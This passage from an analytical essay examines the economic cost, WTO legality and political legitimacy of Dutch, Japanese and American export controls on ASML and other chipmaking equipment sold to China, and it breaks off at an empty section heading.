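Early buying distorts any comparison of sales before and after a rule. Suppose a Chinese fab plans to buy 10 machines a year for four years, then learns that a ban will begin after the second year. It buys 10 in the first year, 30 in the second and none after that. Comparing only the first two years would suggest that the ban had tripled sales. Sales then fall from 30 to zero when the ban begins, but the seller has still sold all 40 machines the fab planned to buy.

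A useful estimate should compare ASML's actual sales with what it would have sold without the rules. In January 2024, the company estimated that American and Dutch restrictions together would reduce its sales to China by 10 to 15 percent that year. Sterling (2024), in *ASML expects US, Dutch export rules to hit China sales by 10-15%*, specifies that this meant "potential" sales, so the estimate is consistent with the 41 percent rise in actual sales to China in 2024.

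If the forecast was right, the €10.2 billion that ASML sold to China in 2024 was what remained after the loss. Without the restrictions it would have sold between

€10.2 billion ÷ 0.90 = €11.3 billion

€10.2 billion ÷ 0.85 = €12.0 billion

The loss was then €1.1 to €1.8 billion, or about 4 to 6 percent of ASML's total sales. The Dutch order caused only part of this loss. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, attributed it both to newer machines that needed Dutch licences and to older ones that the United States had blocked for "a handful of fabs".

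Even this may be too high, because ASML could sell some of the machines to other customers. That was probably easier in January 2023, when it said that demand exceeded its capacity, than in 2025, when it reported weak demand for its mainstream DUV machines outside China. Its worldwide immersion sales rose from €9.0 billion in 2023 to €9.7 billion in 2024 and €10.3 billion in 2025.

These figures come from company forecasts and accounts, not an econometric estimate. One way to estimate the effect would be to compare sales of controlled and uncontrolled machines, in China and elsewhere, before and after September 2023. But ASML's accounts list sales by type of machine and by country, not by type within each country. The uncontrolled machines would also make a poor comparison group, because a fab that could not get an NXT:2000i might buy an NXT:1980i instead. That would widen the gap in sales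 between the two types and make the rule look costlier than it was.

### What Japanese suppliers had at stake

Japan's equipment makers depended on China more than their competitors did. In *Japanese semiconductor equipment makers worse hit by export controls than western peers*, Chiang and Ke compared exports from 2021, two years before Japan's chip export controls.

| Country | Equipment exports to China | Share of the country's equipment exports |
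|---|---|---|
| Japan | $11.8 billion | 39% |
| United States | $6.8 billion | 26% |
| Netherlands | $2.5 billion | 12.5% |

About ten Japanese companies made products on METI's list, including Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Screen, which specialises in cleaning machines. Tokyo Electron made 26 percent of its sales in China in 2021. One in five of the immersion machines Nikon sold in 2022 went to China. Some suppliers complained that the Japanese rules were vaguer than the American ones, which made the effect on their business harder to predict.

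Chiang and Ke concluded from these numbers that Japanese companies would suffer most. But the numbers measure exposure before the controls rather than actual losses. They include equipment that METI left uncontrolled, and METI could still license exports of the rest. ASML's Chinese sales grew rapidly under controls that many expected to hurt it. The losses of Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Screen could therefore have been small. The figures do show that the Japanese government put a larger part of its equipment trade at risk than the Dutch government did.

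### The argument from commercial rivalry

In December 2022, van der Lugt and van der Putten argued that alignment would cost European companies much more than American ones. They wrote that the new rules concentrated on lithography and deposition, where European companies were strong, and left out etching, where American companies led. They also believed that American companies found it easier to get export licences. Nikon, with 5 percent of the market for advanced DUV machines, stood to gain on ASML, which had the other 95 percent. Nikon was already advertising its machines in China as free of American technology.

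If they were right, it would be harder to believe that the Dutch government agreed freely, since few governments would choose to handicap their most valuable company to help its rivals. But much of their argument does not fit the rules that followed.

American companies also led in deposition, so the eleven machines on the American list of October 2022 were mostly their products. The list left out etching tools, but the end-use control covered American ones going to advanced Chinese fabs, and Japan later listed three kinds of etching machine. The American company Lam Research expected to lose up to $2.5 billion in revenue in 2023, while ASML expected no material effect. American companies also had to stop servicing some Chinese customers, which cost Applied Materials $400 million in its 2025 financial year, according to TrendForce. ASML could continue to service its machines in China.

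The rules did not give Nikon an advantage either. From July 2023 it needed a Japanese licence to send any immersion machine to China, while until September 2024 ASML could sell its older immersion machines without any licence to Chinese fabs making less advanced chips. METI's later appeal to a "level playing field" makes sense if Japanese officials thought Nikon had fared worse than ASML.

The claim about easier American licences is harder to test, because governments do not publish most licensing decisions. The US government approved Nvidia's chip sales in 2025, which gives the claim some support, but Nvidia does not compete with ASML.

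The commercial argument is more convincing in a narrower form. The rules did not favour American equipment makers over ASML, because no American company makes immersion machines and so none could take over its Chinese customers. But American makers of deposition and etching tools gained from any allied rule that stopped foreign rivals from replacing their restricted sales to China. American chipmakers such as Micron also gain if CXMT and YMTC cannot expand. The US government thus had a commercial interest in alignment as well as a security interest.

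### The cost of a servicing ban

The MATCH Act would cost ASML much more, because it would stop both sales of immersion machines to China and the servicing of those already there. China has about 343 ASML immersion machines, according to 虎嗅网's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026).

| Estimate | Measures it assumes | Expected effect on ASML |
|---|---|---|
| ASML, March 2023 | The planned Dutch controls | No material effect |
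| ASML, January 2024 | The Dutch and American controls then in force | 10–15% less in potential sales to China |
| Bank of America, 2026 | A full ban on immersion sales and servicing in China | Total revenue down 14–15%, operating profit down 16–17% |
| JPMorgan, November 2026 | The MATCH Act | Total revenue down 10%, earnings per share down about 12% |

IO+ attributed the largest of these estimates, a revenue loss of 14 to 15 percent, to Dassen and described it as the effect of a servicing ban alone. 虎嗅网 and *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* both attribute it to Bank of America and describe it as the combined effect of a ban on sales and servicing. The bank's figure is gross, so it doesn't account for anything ASML might do to offset the loss. JPMorgan's revenue figure is for 2028, according to Nieuws.nl's *Analisten* (2026).

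Servicing accounts for only a small part of these losses. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives the usual estimate of ASML's service revenue in China as $1 billion to $1.5 billion, less than 5 percent of its total sales. The existing controls may have cost roughly the same amount in 2024, so money alone does not explain why the Dutch government declined to ban servicing that year. It may have objected more to abandoning customers who had bought their machines legally, or it may have feared Chinese retaliation.

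A servicing ban would be far more serious for Chinese fabs. IO+ expects that without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips they produce would be falling within 12 to 18 months. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that other technicians could take over and that a ban would push China to build its own maintenance industry. Dassen adds that the act would speed up the development of competing machines. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and push the company out anyway. Both sides expect China to try to replace ASML, but they disagree about whether a ban would make that happen sooner, which determines how many years of sales ASML would lose because of the ban.

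### What the cost implies about motive

The more a government stands to lose from a control, the stronger its reasons for accepting it must be, whether those are its own security reasons or American pressure. In the simple model used earlier, the two together had to outweigh drawbacks of 10. If the drawbacks are only 2, security reasons of 3 would be enough without any pressure, and pressure of 3 would be enough without any security reasons. The size of the loss therefore indicates how strong the two must be in total, but not how much each contributes.

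The relevant cost is the one ministers expected when they decided. In early 2023 they could not foresee the rise in Chinese purchases, but they knew that ASML had more orders than it could fill and expected no material effect from the controls. The exemption for older machines also kept the expected cost low. The Dutch decision is therefore equally weak evidence that ministers strongly believed in the danger and that they faced a severe threat.

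Whether the Dutch could bear to refuse is a separate matter, which depends on what refusal would have cost. ASML sold 53 EUV machines for €9.1 billion in 2023, a third of its total sales. All of that business depended on the American laser that, according to Baazil and Koc, American officials had threatened to withhold in 2019. Suppose compliance would cost ASML €1 billion a year in sales. Judged by sales alone, refusing would then be the worse choice if the Americans had more than about a one-in-nine chance of cutting off the laser for a year:

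€1 billion ÷ €9.1 billion = 0.11

Nobody has reported such a threat in 2023, but the calculation shows that even a slight fear of one could have been enough to make the Dutch agree to a rule that cost little to follow. The low cost of complying therefore does not prove that they were free to refuse.

A Dutch rule that adopted the MATCH Act's terms would be easier to interpret. US pressure would be the more likely explanation, because the rule could cost ASML a tenth of its revenue or more and Dutch ministers have already called the bill unacceptable.

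## China's objections in diplomacy and trade law

A servicing ban would hurt Chinese fabs most, and China's government has objected to the controls at every stage since October 2022. Its foreign ministry condemned the American rule on 8 October, the day after the United States issued it. Within two weeks, Chinese delegates criticised the rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Their main objection was that it breached the principle that members treat each other alike, according to Kanth's *WTO* (2022), a report for the Third World Network.

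### The complaint against the United States

On 12 December 2022 China requested consultations with the United States, the first step in a WTO dispute. If such talks fail, the complaining country can ask for a panel, usually of three experts, to rule on the case. The dispute has the number DS615. Most of it concerns the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods. Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, lists China's claims, including these:

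| Provision | What it requires | China's charge |
|---|---|---|
| GATT article I | Equal treatment of exports, whichever member they go to | Goods for China face stricter rules than the same goods for others |
| GATT article XI | No export restrictions other than duties, taxes and charges | The licence requirements restrict exports to China |
| GATT article X | Prompt publication and fair administration of trade rules | The US government told some chip companies to apply for licences before it had published the rule |
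| Services agreement, article VI | Reasonable and impartial administration of rules on services | The limits on US persons fail this test |
| Intellectual property agreement, article 28 | Patent owners can transfer and license their patents | The controls prevent them from doing so |

China also complained that the American control list had about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under the international regimes. It argued that the real aim of the controls was to preserve an American lead, and quoted the US export control statute, which lists leadership in science and technology as a goal.

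China did not name the Netherlands or Japan as respondents, though *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported a Dutch agreement to restrict chip exports on the day China filed. Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade* that China accused the United States of having "compelled other members to follow suit" and of trespassing on their sovereign rights. China was thus defending the sovereignty of two governments that were about to restrict sales to Chinese companies. In June 2024 the state-run Global Times similarly claimed that the Dutch and Japanese governments could only "feel angry but dare not to speak out". China took no part in the talks and published no evidence from them, so its accusation adds little to what journalists had already reported about American pressure.

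The United States agreed to consult with China but denied that the WTO could decide the matter. In a letter to Taiwan, the American ambassador to the WTO wrote that issues of national security are "not susceptible to review or capable of resolution" by the WTO's dispute procedure (Pagán, 2023). Taiwan had asked to join the consultations because its companies earned 26 percent of the world's chip revenue. The United States accepted Taiwan's request and refused a similar one from Russia.

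The WTO listed DS615 as in consultations at the end of 2022. China expanded the complaint in 2023 and again in January 2025, after the United States extended its controls, but had still not taken it to a panel when Jaffe's article appeared in 2026. A respondent can block a request for a panel only once, so American opposition cannot explain the delay. China may have seen little use in a ruling it could not enforce, or it may not have wanted a precedent that would also limit its own export controls.

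### Questions about the unpublished understanding

China raised the role of the Netherlands and Japan at a meeting of the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods on 3 and 4 April 2023. According to Ip in the South China Morning Post, China's representative asked about an agreement between the two countries and the United States: "Does the agreement exist?" If it did, China wanted the three governments to notify it to the WTO so that other members could review it. China also said there was reason to believe the agreement had come about under American pressure.

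Kanth (2023), in *Trade*, gives the replies, relying on people familiar with the closed meeting:

- The United States answered only that the council was the wrong place to discuss national security.
- Japan said that it had long controlled exports under its own foreign exchange and trade law, and did so consistently with WTO rules.
- The European Union, which represents the Netherlands at the WTO, described the Dutch plan as a national measure that European law allows.

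None of these replies confirms or denies that an agreement existed. Agence Europe's *Beijing complains about Dutch export controls on semiconductors* (2023) and the trade newsletter WTTL describe the same exchange, so Kanth's account is probably accurate.

The allies presented their rules as separate national decisions, so China had no joint act to challenge. China tried again in July, asking why three WTO members had introduced controls on the same sector within such a short time. According to WTTL, the United States repeated that this was the wrong forum, and the European Union and Japan maintained that their measures complied with WTO rules.

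China had a stronger case for demanding openness about the export control rules than about the informal understanding between the governments. WTO members have agreed to notify the organization of all their quantitative restrictions, including licences that officials can refuse, and to name the provision that justifies each one. Jaffe found no sign that the United States had notified its chip controls in this way. It is much less clear that governments must notify the WTO of a non-binding understanding.

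### Protests to The Hague and Tokyo

The Chinese ambassador in The Hague, Tan Jian, protested through the press. On 20 March 2023 *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported his remarks under a headline about China warning the Dutch cabinet after an "ASML boycott". A parliamentary committee asked Schreinemacher to respond. In her reply of 21 April, she wrote that Tan was responsible for his own statements, and that the cabinet valued respectful communication and would raise its concerns about this case too. She also cited the €73 billion of trade between the two countries in 2021.

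Schreinemacher wrote in her letter that the Netherlands was discussing the planned measures with other countries, "including China", so the Dutch did speak to China before their order took effect. She described the purpose of the talks as explaining the Dutch considerations and removing uncertainty. She did not suggest that Chinese objections might change the rule, which she had announced six weeks earlier.

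China objected to Japan's controls at a higher level. On 2 April 2023, two days after METI announced its draft, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, reminded his Japanese counterpart in Beijing that the United States had once suppressed Japan's own chip industry. On 4 April the Chinese commerce ministry expressed serious concern about the draft and called on Japan to correct its "wrong practice", according to The Jakarta Post (2023). The China Semiconductor Industry Association, with 744 members, had already condemned the reported three-way agreement in February as an attempt to exclude Chinese companies from free competition, the South China Morning Post reported.

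### Export licences under article XI

China's strongest claim is probably under article XI of the GATT, which prohibits members from restricting exports to one another and expressly mentions export licences. Licensing under the chip controls is more than a formality because officials can refuse a licence, rather than having to grant one to every applicant.

Past panels have treated that discretion as a restriction in itself. In a 1999 case about Indian import licences, the panel held that a discretionary licensing system limits trade by its nature, since officials may refuse to permit some of it. The panel relied on a 1988 case about Japanese chip exports. Japan had agreed with the United States to monitor these exports so that they would not be sold too cheaply, and it then took up to three months to license shipments to other countries. The European Economic Community, which was not part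 of the agreement, complained and won. The agreement did not take away the Community's rights under the GATT.

The United States could answer that article XI is about quotas and that its drafters had in mind licences for sharing out a limited quantity of exports. Jaffe finds some support for this in a case that the United States, the European Union and Japan brought against Chinese limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. They challenged China's export quotas under article XI but not its rules about which companies could export. South Korea took the opposite view in 2019, when it invoked article XI against Japanese licences that involved no quota. It withdrew the case in 2023 before a panel ruled, and no panel has yet applied the article to security controls.

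If China's reading is right, the Dutch and Japanese rules also breach article XI unless an exception applies. Case-by-case review would not change this, because the power to refuse an application makes a licence a restriction. Country-neutral wording would not change it either, because article XI protects exports to every member. That wording is a stronger defence under article I, which prohibits discrimination, but Japan weakens this defence by offering lighter procedures for 42 destinations and not for China. South Korea's complaint similarly objected that Japan had stopped allowing bulk licences for certain goods going to Korean buyers.

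### The security exception

The legality of all three countries' controls therefore depends on article XXI, the GATT's security exception. It lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". Two of the three subparagraphs that follow are relevant here. Subparagraph (ii) covers trade in arms and in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. Subparagraph (iii) covers action in time of "war or other emergency in international relations".

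The United States holds that the words "which it considers" make the whole exception self-judging, so a panel can only record that a member has invoked it. This view has a precedent from 1949, when Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences that discriminated against Eastern Europe. Czechoslovakia warned that if the exception covered everything that could be used in war, almost any civilian industry would qualify. The other GATT members declined to examine whether the licences broke the ordinary rules and rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. But this was a vote among governments, many of them American allies, and they did not legally define the exception's limits.

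A WTO panel interpreted article XXI for the first time in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and argued that the panel had no power to review this. The United States took nearly the same position. The panel disagreed with both and proceeded as follows:

1. It decided for itself whether there was a war or other emergency. The conflict that followed Russia's seizure of Crimea clearly qualified.
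2. It left Russia to define its essential security interests, provided that it did so in good faith.
3. It asked whether the restrictions could plausibly protect those interests, and found that they could.

Russia won, but the ruling allows a panel to reject another government's defence. In 2020, a panel partly rejected Saudi Arabia's defence in a case about the piracy of Qatari television broadcasts. The panel accepted that there was an emergency in Saudi Arabia's relations with Qatar, but saw no plausible connection between Saudi security and the failure to prosecute the pirates.

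The United States then lost several cases in December 2022 in which it had cited security to defend its tariffs on steel and aluminium and a rule that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China". The panels did not find an emergency in either situation. In the Hong Kong case, the panel wrote that an emergency requires "a breakdown or near-breakdown" in relations, and that American concerns about human rights there had not reached that point. The steel rulings came out three days before China filed DS615, giving Chinese officials new support for their view that a panel can review a security claim.

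China accuses the United States of abusing the security exception. Its delegates told the Goods Council in April 2023 that each abuse was like a broken window that invites more damage, until the exception becomes the rule. They objected in particular to the American claim that no panel may review its use of the exception. This matches China's position in the Russian case, where it supported review but also asked for "extreme caution" so that members could still protect their security. China has therefore not argued that security controls are illegal in general.

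The United States would have a stronger substantive defense under subparagraph (ii), which does not require an emergency. Jaffe thinks a panel would probably accept the link between advanced chips and the Chinese military, partly because Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained restricted Nvidia chips. Lithography machines are one step further from a weapon, because a fab must first use them to make the chips that go into a radar or missile. The word "indirectly" may cover these machines, but the argument is weaker for a fab that supplies carmakers and has no known military customers.

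The H200 sales make the American defence even harder. A panel could ask why chipmaking machines threaten American security when the United States sells China chips well above its original limit. The United States could reply that it chooses the buyers. The Dutch and Japanese rules may be easier to defend than the American ones, because neither government has sold such chips and both gave military use as their reason. Dutch ministers evidently had the national security exception in mind in December 2022, when they noted in their answers to Hammelburg and colleagues that WTO rules allow export controls on those grounds.

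### Why a final ruling is unlikely

A WTO member that loses before a panel can appeal to the Appellate Body, but all seven of its seats are empty because the United States has blocked new appointments. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members to start filling them. It was the 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had created obligations that members never agreed to.

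Members do not adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can appeal to the empty Appellate Body and avoid a binding result. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong rulings. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, reported that it did so again in February 2026, after China won a case about American clean energy tax credits. If China won DS615, the United States would almost certainly appeal in the same way.

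China, Japan and the European Union belong to an interim arrangement that replaces the Appellate Body with arbitration in disputes between its participants. The United States does not take part. China could therefore obtain a final ruling on the Japanese or Dutch controls, but not on the American controls they resemble. It did not bring such a case when the rules came out in 2023. It may have wanted to avoid pushing the two countries closer to Washington, and it also risked a ruling that the security exception covers their controls.

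### China's countermeasures

China has answered with trade controls of its own, many of them on minerals of which it is the main supplier.

| Start or announcement | Measure | Target | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and June 2021 | Rules against complying with certain foreign measures | Companies and individuals | In force |
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, used in chips | No named country | In force |
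| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony | United States | Suspended in November 2025, until 27 November 2026 |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | No named country | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for certain foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths | All countries | Suspended in November 2025, until 10 November 2026 |
| February 2026 | Closer checks on exports to 20 Japanese companies and organisations | Japan | In force |

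The suspensions were part of a truce in which the United States paused for one year a rule extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Both end dates have passed, so the suspended measures apply again unless Beijing extended the truce. Meanwhile, China kept building up its export control system. In June 2026 its commerce ministry issued a notice on how to report violations of the controls on strategic minerals (translated in MOFCOM, 2026). In October, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*, the ministry added 40 products to a list that requires registration before export.

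China announced the gallium and germanium licence requirements on 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its order. The timing suggests retaliation, but China presented the requirements as ordinary export controls and named no country. The 2024 ban was open retaliation for new American chip rules.

China's steps against Japan and the Netherlands are harder to connect with the 2023 controls. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation, China's official reason for listing the 20 Japanese organisations was that it could not verify who would use the goods or for what. The listing also followed months of tension over Japanese statements about Taiwan. In October 2025 China stopped exports from the Chinese operations of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, after the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions. That dispute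 was about control of the company, and both sides eased their measures within weeks, but it gave Dutch ministers an idea of how much Chinese retaliation could harm European industry.

Under the commerce ministry's blocking rules of January 2021, a Chinese company must report a foreign law that improperly stops it from trading with a third country. The ministry can then forbid compliance with that law, and a company that suffers a loss can sue whoever complied. The rules would apply well if the MATCH Act prevented a Chinese fab from having its Dutch machines serviced, but not if the Dutch government refused to allow the servicing under Dutch law, because no third country would be involved.

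The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 goes further by prohibiting anyone from carrying out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and it allows the victims to sue. ASML could argue that the Dutch controls do not discriminate because they name no country, so their wording may protect the company in China as well as the Dutch government at the WTO. ASML would not have this defence if it obeyed the MATCH Act. China's commerce ministry warned in April 2026 that it would take "necessary measures" if the bill became law (Ma, 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML exposes ‘America First’ tech*).

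### The charge of inconsistency

China's critics reply that it imposes the same kind of export controls it condemns. At the Goods Council meeting of July 2023, seven members, including Japan and the European Union, criticised China's new licensing requirements for gallium and germanium exports. China answered that the requirements were not a ban and followed common international practice. Japan had defended its own controls to China in much the same way in April.

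The resemblance has grown since then. The 2024 ban also applied to people in other countries who passed Chinese gallium on to American buyers. The October 2025 rules adopted a de minimis threshold like the American one, but set it at 0.1 percent for certain goods such as magnets, compared with the general American figure of 25 percent. A foreign magnet worth €1,000 would have needed a Chinese licence if it contained €1 of controlled Chinese rare earths. Although China suspended this part of the rules before it took effect, it had claimed the power to require licences for foreign-made goods.

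China has also broken article XI itself. Panels ruled against its restrictions on raw materials in 2012 and on rare earths in 2014. In the raw materials case, the panel objected that Chinese officials had undefined discretion in granting licences, and China now makes a similar allegation against the United States.

China cannot credibly argue that no state may control goods made abroad while it requires licences for foreign-made magnets. Retaliation could excuse a measure against the United States, but China's October 2025 rules applied to companies everywhere, including those in countries that had never restricted chip exports.

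China's own controls on mineral exports leave its legal complaint largely unaffected. WTO members do not lose their rights by breaking the rules themselves. The remedy for a Chinese breach is a separate case against China, like the one the United States, the European Union and Japan brought over rare earths. If article XI prohibits discretionary licences and no exception applies, the American rule is unlawful whatever China does with its minerals. China's behaviour does show that it claims the same power over foreign companies as the United States, although neither government accepts the other's use of it.

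China's countermeasures do not imply that it has accepted the controls. In international law, a state's silence can count as acquiescence when it had reason to protest, but China protested the day after the American rule appeared and has published annual criticisms of American conduct at the WTO since 2023 (MOFCOM, 2025). When the US government moved to close further "loopholes" in June 2026, a ministry spokesperson said that China "has always opposed this" (闫, 2026). Chinese fabs have bought all or nearly all the machines that the rules allowed, but buying what is permitted does not mean agreeing to the restrictions. The export control dialogue that the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers reaffirmed in Beijing on 25 November 2026 does not imply acceptance either, since governments hold such talks because they disagree.

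## Whether the allies' agreement gives the rules standing toward China

A government can object to a policy it had no right to decide, so China's protests do not settle whether the three governments needed its consent, or whether Dutch and Japanese consent could take its place. Both are questions of legitimacy, meaning the right to make a rule for others, and a rule can be good even if its maker lacked that right.

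Whether the rules have standing toward China depends largely on what they require of it. A farmer who stops selling water to his neighbour is only making a decision about his own well. If he also tells her how to use the water she already has, he claims authority over her. Most of the chip controls are like the refusal to sell, but some of the American ones are like the instruction.

### Whether more governments make a rule binding on China

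A rule does not gain authority over China just because three governments back it instead of one. If most members of a club vote to raise the fee, the others must pay it too, because they accepted the voting procedure when they joined. China never joined a body that let the United States, the Netherlands and Japan decide for it. If three farmers agree to stop selling water to a fourth, each of them owes something to the other two, but the fourth has no new duty to anyone.

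The same principle applies to treaties under international law. Under article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty gives a third state neither rights nor obligations unless that state consents. Under article 35, an obligation arises only if the parties intend to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. A 1986 convention repeats the general rule for treaties involving international organisations. According to *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a legal commentary, the drafters hardly debated the principle and argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions.

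The January 2023 understanding is not a published treaty, so these articles apply to it only by analogy, which gives China limited help. The analogy rules out any claim that Chinese companies have a duty to the three governments to keep their chipmaking below a certain level. But it does not require ASML to sell to those companies, because losing a supplier does not impose an obligation on China.

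The number of participating states would matter if the controls were becoming customary law. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which *Session 11 VCLT Articles 39. and 40* reproduces, allows a treaty rule to bind a third state once it has become custom. That requires widespread practice which states regard as law, and three governments' licensing lists fall far short of it. China imitated the American practice of controlling foreign-made goods in its October 2025 rules on rare earths, but neither the Netherlands nor Japan has a comparable rule.

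The allies' consent can settle one of China's complaints. At the WTO, China accused the United States of infringing other members' sovereign rights. Those rights belong to the Netherlands and Japan, so if both governments agreed freely, the United States did not infringe them. Their consent does not settle China's complaint on its own behalf, because the Dutch government can agree to restrict ASML's trade, but the Chinese fabs that cannot buy the machines had no part in that decision.

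### A state's control over its own exporters

A better defence of the controls does not depend on China's consent. Each government decides what companies subject to its laws may sell abroad, and nobody expects a state to ask foreign buyers for permission before limiting its arms exports.

The philosophical debate about immigration tests this defence well, because border controls also exclude people who had no vote on them. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) argues that no democracy may decide its border policy alone. He starts from personal autonomy, which requires the mental capacity to plan, an adequate range of valuable options, and independence from the will of others. Coercion always invades independence, even if it leaves a person plenty of options. On the democratic view, a state must therefore justify its coercion to everyone subject to it by giving them a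 part in making the rules. Border guards and the threat of prison coerce foreigners as well as citizens, so Abizadeh concludes foreigners must have a say. He doesn't think it is enough for foreigners to find the policy reasonable, since even fair laws lack democratic legitimacy if an enlightened autocrat decrees them.

Miller (2010), in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive*, replied that border controls prevent people from acting but do not coerce them. He defines coercion as making someone do a particular thing, and prevention as closing off one course of action while leaving enough others. If Jane tells Peter that she will not go with him to a certain Thai restaurant, she rules out one of his many options for the evening but does not coerce him.

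Abizadeh changed the example in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010). If Jane threatens to kill or imprison Peter for going to the restaurant, she coerces him, even though he can still go to every other restaurant in town. Laws against murder also only prevent an act, and few democrats would let a government make them without the people's participation.

This reply is convincing about threats of force. James, in *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, accepts it but doubts that a state threatens every foreigner. James cycles past a prison without being subject to its guards, and would become subject to them only after being sentenced or applying to visit. On this view, a Zambian who never tries to enter the United States is not subject to American border law.

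Abizadeh's argument favours the exporting governments. He rests it on whom a state coerces, and deliberately avoids the broader claim that everyone affected deserves a vote. Dutch officials threaten to punish ASML for shipping an immersion machine, but they do not threaten a Chinese fab for trying to buy one. The fab is in the position of Peter in Miller's original example, who has lost a companion for one outing. Even someone who agrees with Abizadeh about borders could therefore accept the Netherlands regulating ASML without asking China.

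| Rule | Who risks a penalty for breaking it | Whether they can vote in the country that made it |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch licences for chipmaking equipment | Exporters in the Netherlands | Their Dutch managers and staff can |
| Japanese licences for chipmaking equipment | Exporters in Japan | Their Japanese managers and staff can |
| American limits on US persons | American citizens, permanent residents and companies | Citizens can, permanent residents cannot |
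| American rules for foreign-made goods | Sellers outside the United States | Generally not |
| American rules for transfers within China | Chinese companies holding controlled American goods | No |

In the last case, the United States does threaten Chinese companies directly. American export law continues to cover controlled goods after they arrive, so a Chinese company may need a licence to pass an American machine on to another fab. A buyer who knew of this condition arguably accepted it with the purchase. That answer is weaker for restrictions that the United States introduced after the sale. Abizadeh's argument is strong here, and Dutch and Japanese agreement does not answer it, because neither government can accept a condition on behalf of a Chinese company.

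### When nearly every supplier refuses

Abizadeh notes that Miller qualifies his distinction, accepting that prevention needs a democratic justification if it leaves people with too few valuable options. Prevention backed by a near-monopoly might leave them with too few.

In *Controlling Immigration in the Name of Self-Determination*, Miller compares states with selective universities. Applicants rejected by Oxford may suffer a serious setback, but nobody thinks they should have had a vote on its admissions policy. The comparison is persuasive partly because rejected applicants can apply elsewhere. It would be less persuasive if one university trained almost all the world's doctors, or if all universities agreed to reject the same applicants.

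Chipmaking equipment comes close to both cases. ASML and Nikon are the only sellers of immersion machines, and the ban on backfilling ended the hope of replacing American tools with Japanese ones. Each government that joins makes the refusal harder for China to get around, so alignment weakens the defence that a state is merely choosing what its own companies sell. States that agree to refuse together owe China a better justification than one state refusing alone would.

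China still has options, though. Autonomy requires an adequate range of options, not any particular one, and it belongs to people more than to industries. Chinese engineers can lead full lives without the newest lithography machine. Their employers can make older chips, apply for Dutch and Japanese licences, buy some American chips and develop their own machines. Outsiders would have a much stronger claim to a say if the allies jointly refused to sell them medicine.

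It therefore seems too strong to conclude that China has a right to share in the decision. A more modest conclusion is that suppliers with so much power over a market need better reasons for refusing to sell than suppliers with many competitors do. Narrow controls are easier to defend by this standard. The Dutch exemption for older immersion machines left Chinese makers of ordinary chips with a supplier, and case-by-case licensing at least lets officials distinguish companies that supply carmakers from those that supply an army. The MATCH Act would do neither, because it would ban sales of immersion machines to the whole country.

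Miller's argument about deportation is also relevant to the act's ban on servicing. He argues that a state may refuse to admit a foreigner but may not expel a resident, because residents have built their lives around where they live. On his view, residents have a right to stay that applicants for entry lack, even when an applicant's need is greater. Similarly, a fab has no claim to an immersion machine it has never owned, but a fab that bought one legally has arranged its production around it and expected maintenance. The analogy is loose, since a company's expectations matter less than a person's home, but it helps explain why someone could accept the limits on new sales and still object to cutting off machines already in use.

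### American rules for foreign companies

The defence that a state may regulate its own exporters does not cover American control of other countries' exporters. Under the October 2023 rule, a few American parts could be enough to subject an older ASML immersion machine to American licensing. ASML is a Dutch company, and Dutch voters have no influence over the Bureau of Industry and Security. Miller himself holds that the equally strong claims of other groups limit a community's right to govern itself. By that standard, American self-government is a poor reason for Washington to control Dutch machines.

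There is a parallel in immigration policy. Governments fine airlines that carry passengers without the right papers, so airline staff turn travellers away before they reach a border. *Examining hidden coercion at state borders* treats such penalties as a hidden form of coercion and argues that they cannot be justified. A Chinese fab is in a similar position to the traveller when a foreign supplier refuses to deal with it because of the threat of an American penalty.

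Alignment removes part of this problem. Since the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect, Dutch officials have decided on exports of ASML's listed machines and Japanese officials on exports of Nikon's, under laws for which their ministers answer to their own parliaments. The American rules of October 2023 and December 2024 made exceptions for equipment that allies controlled themselves. A Chinese company that wants a Nikon machine now mostly faces a Japanese decision about a Japanese product, as the defence requires.

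The allies' agreement solves only part of the problem, because it has not covered every US control. Washington required licenses for some sales of ASML's older machines for ten months before the Dutch listed them. It still restricts US persons who work for foreign suppliers, and it did not exempt South Korea's equipment makers from its December 2024 controls. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, the United States could again control sales of Dutch and Japanese machines against their governments' wishes.

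Even where an ally does the licensing, the defence works only if the decision is the ally's own. If the Dutch cabinet lists a machine solely because Washington would otherwise control it, Dutch officials sign the refusals, but the policy comes from a government that has no authority over ASML. The tests of consent, such as whether a party could have refused, therefore affect China's case. China has no right to insist that the Dutch act freely, but the United States cannot rely on Dutch self-government to defend a rule that it forced the Dutch to adopt.

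### A say for everyone affected

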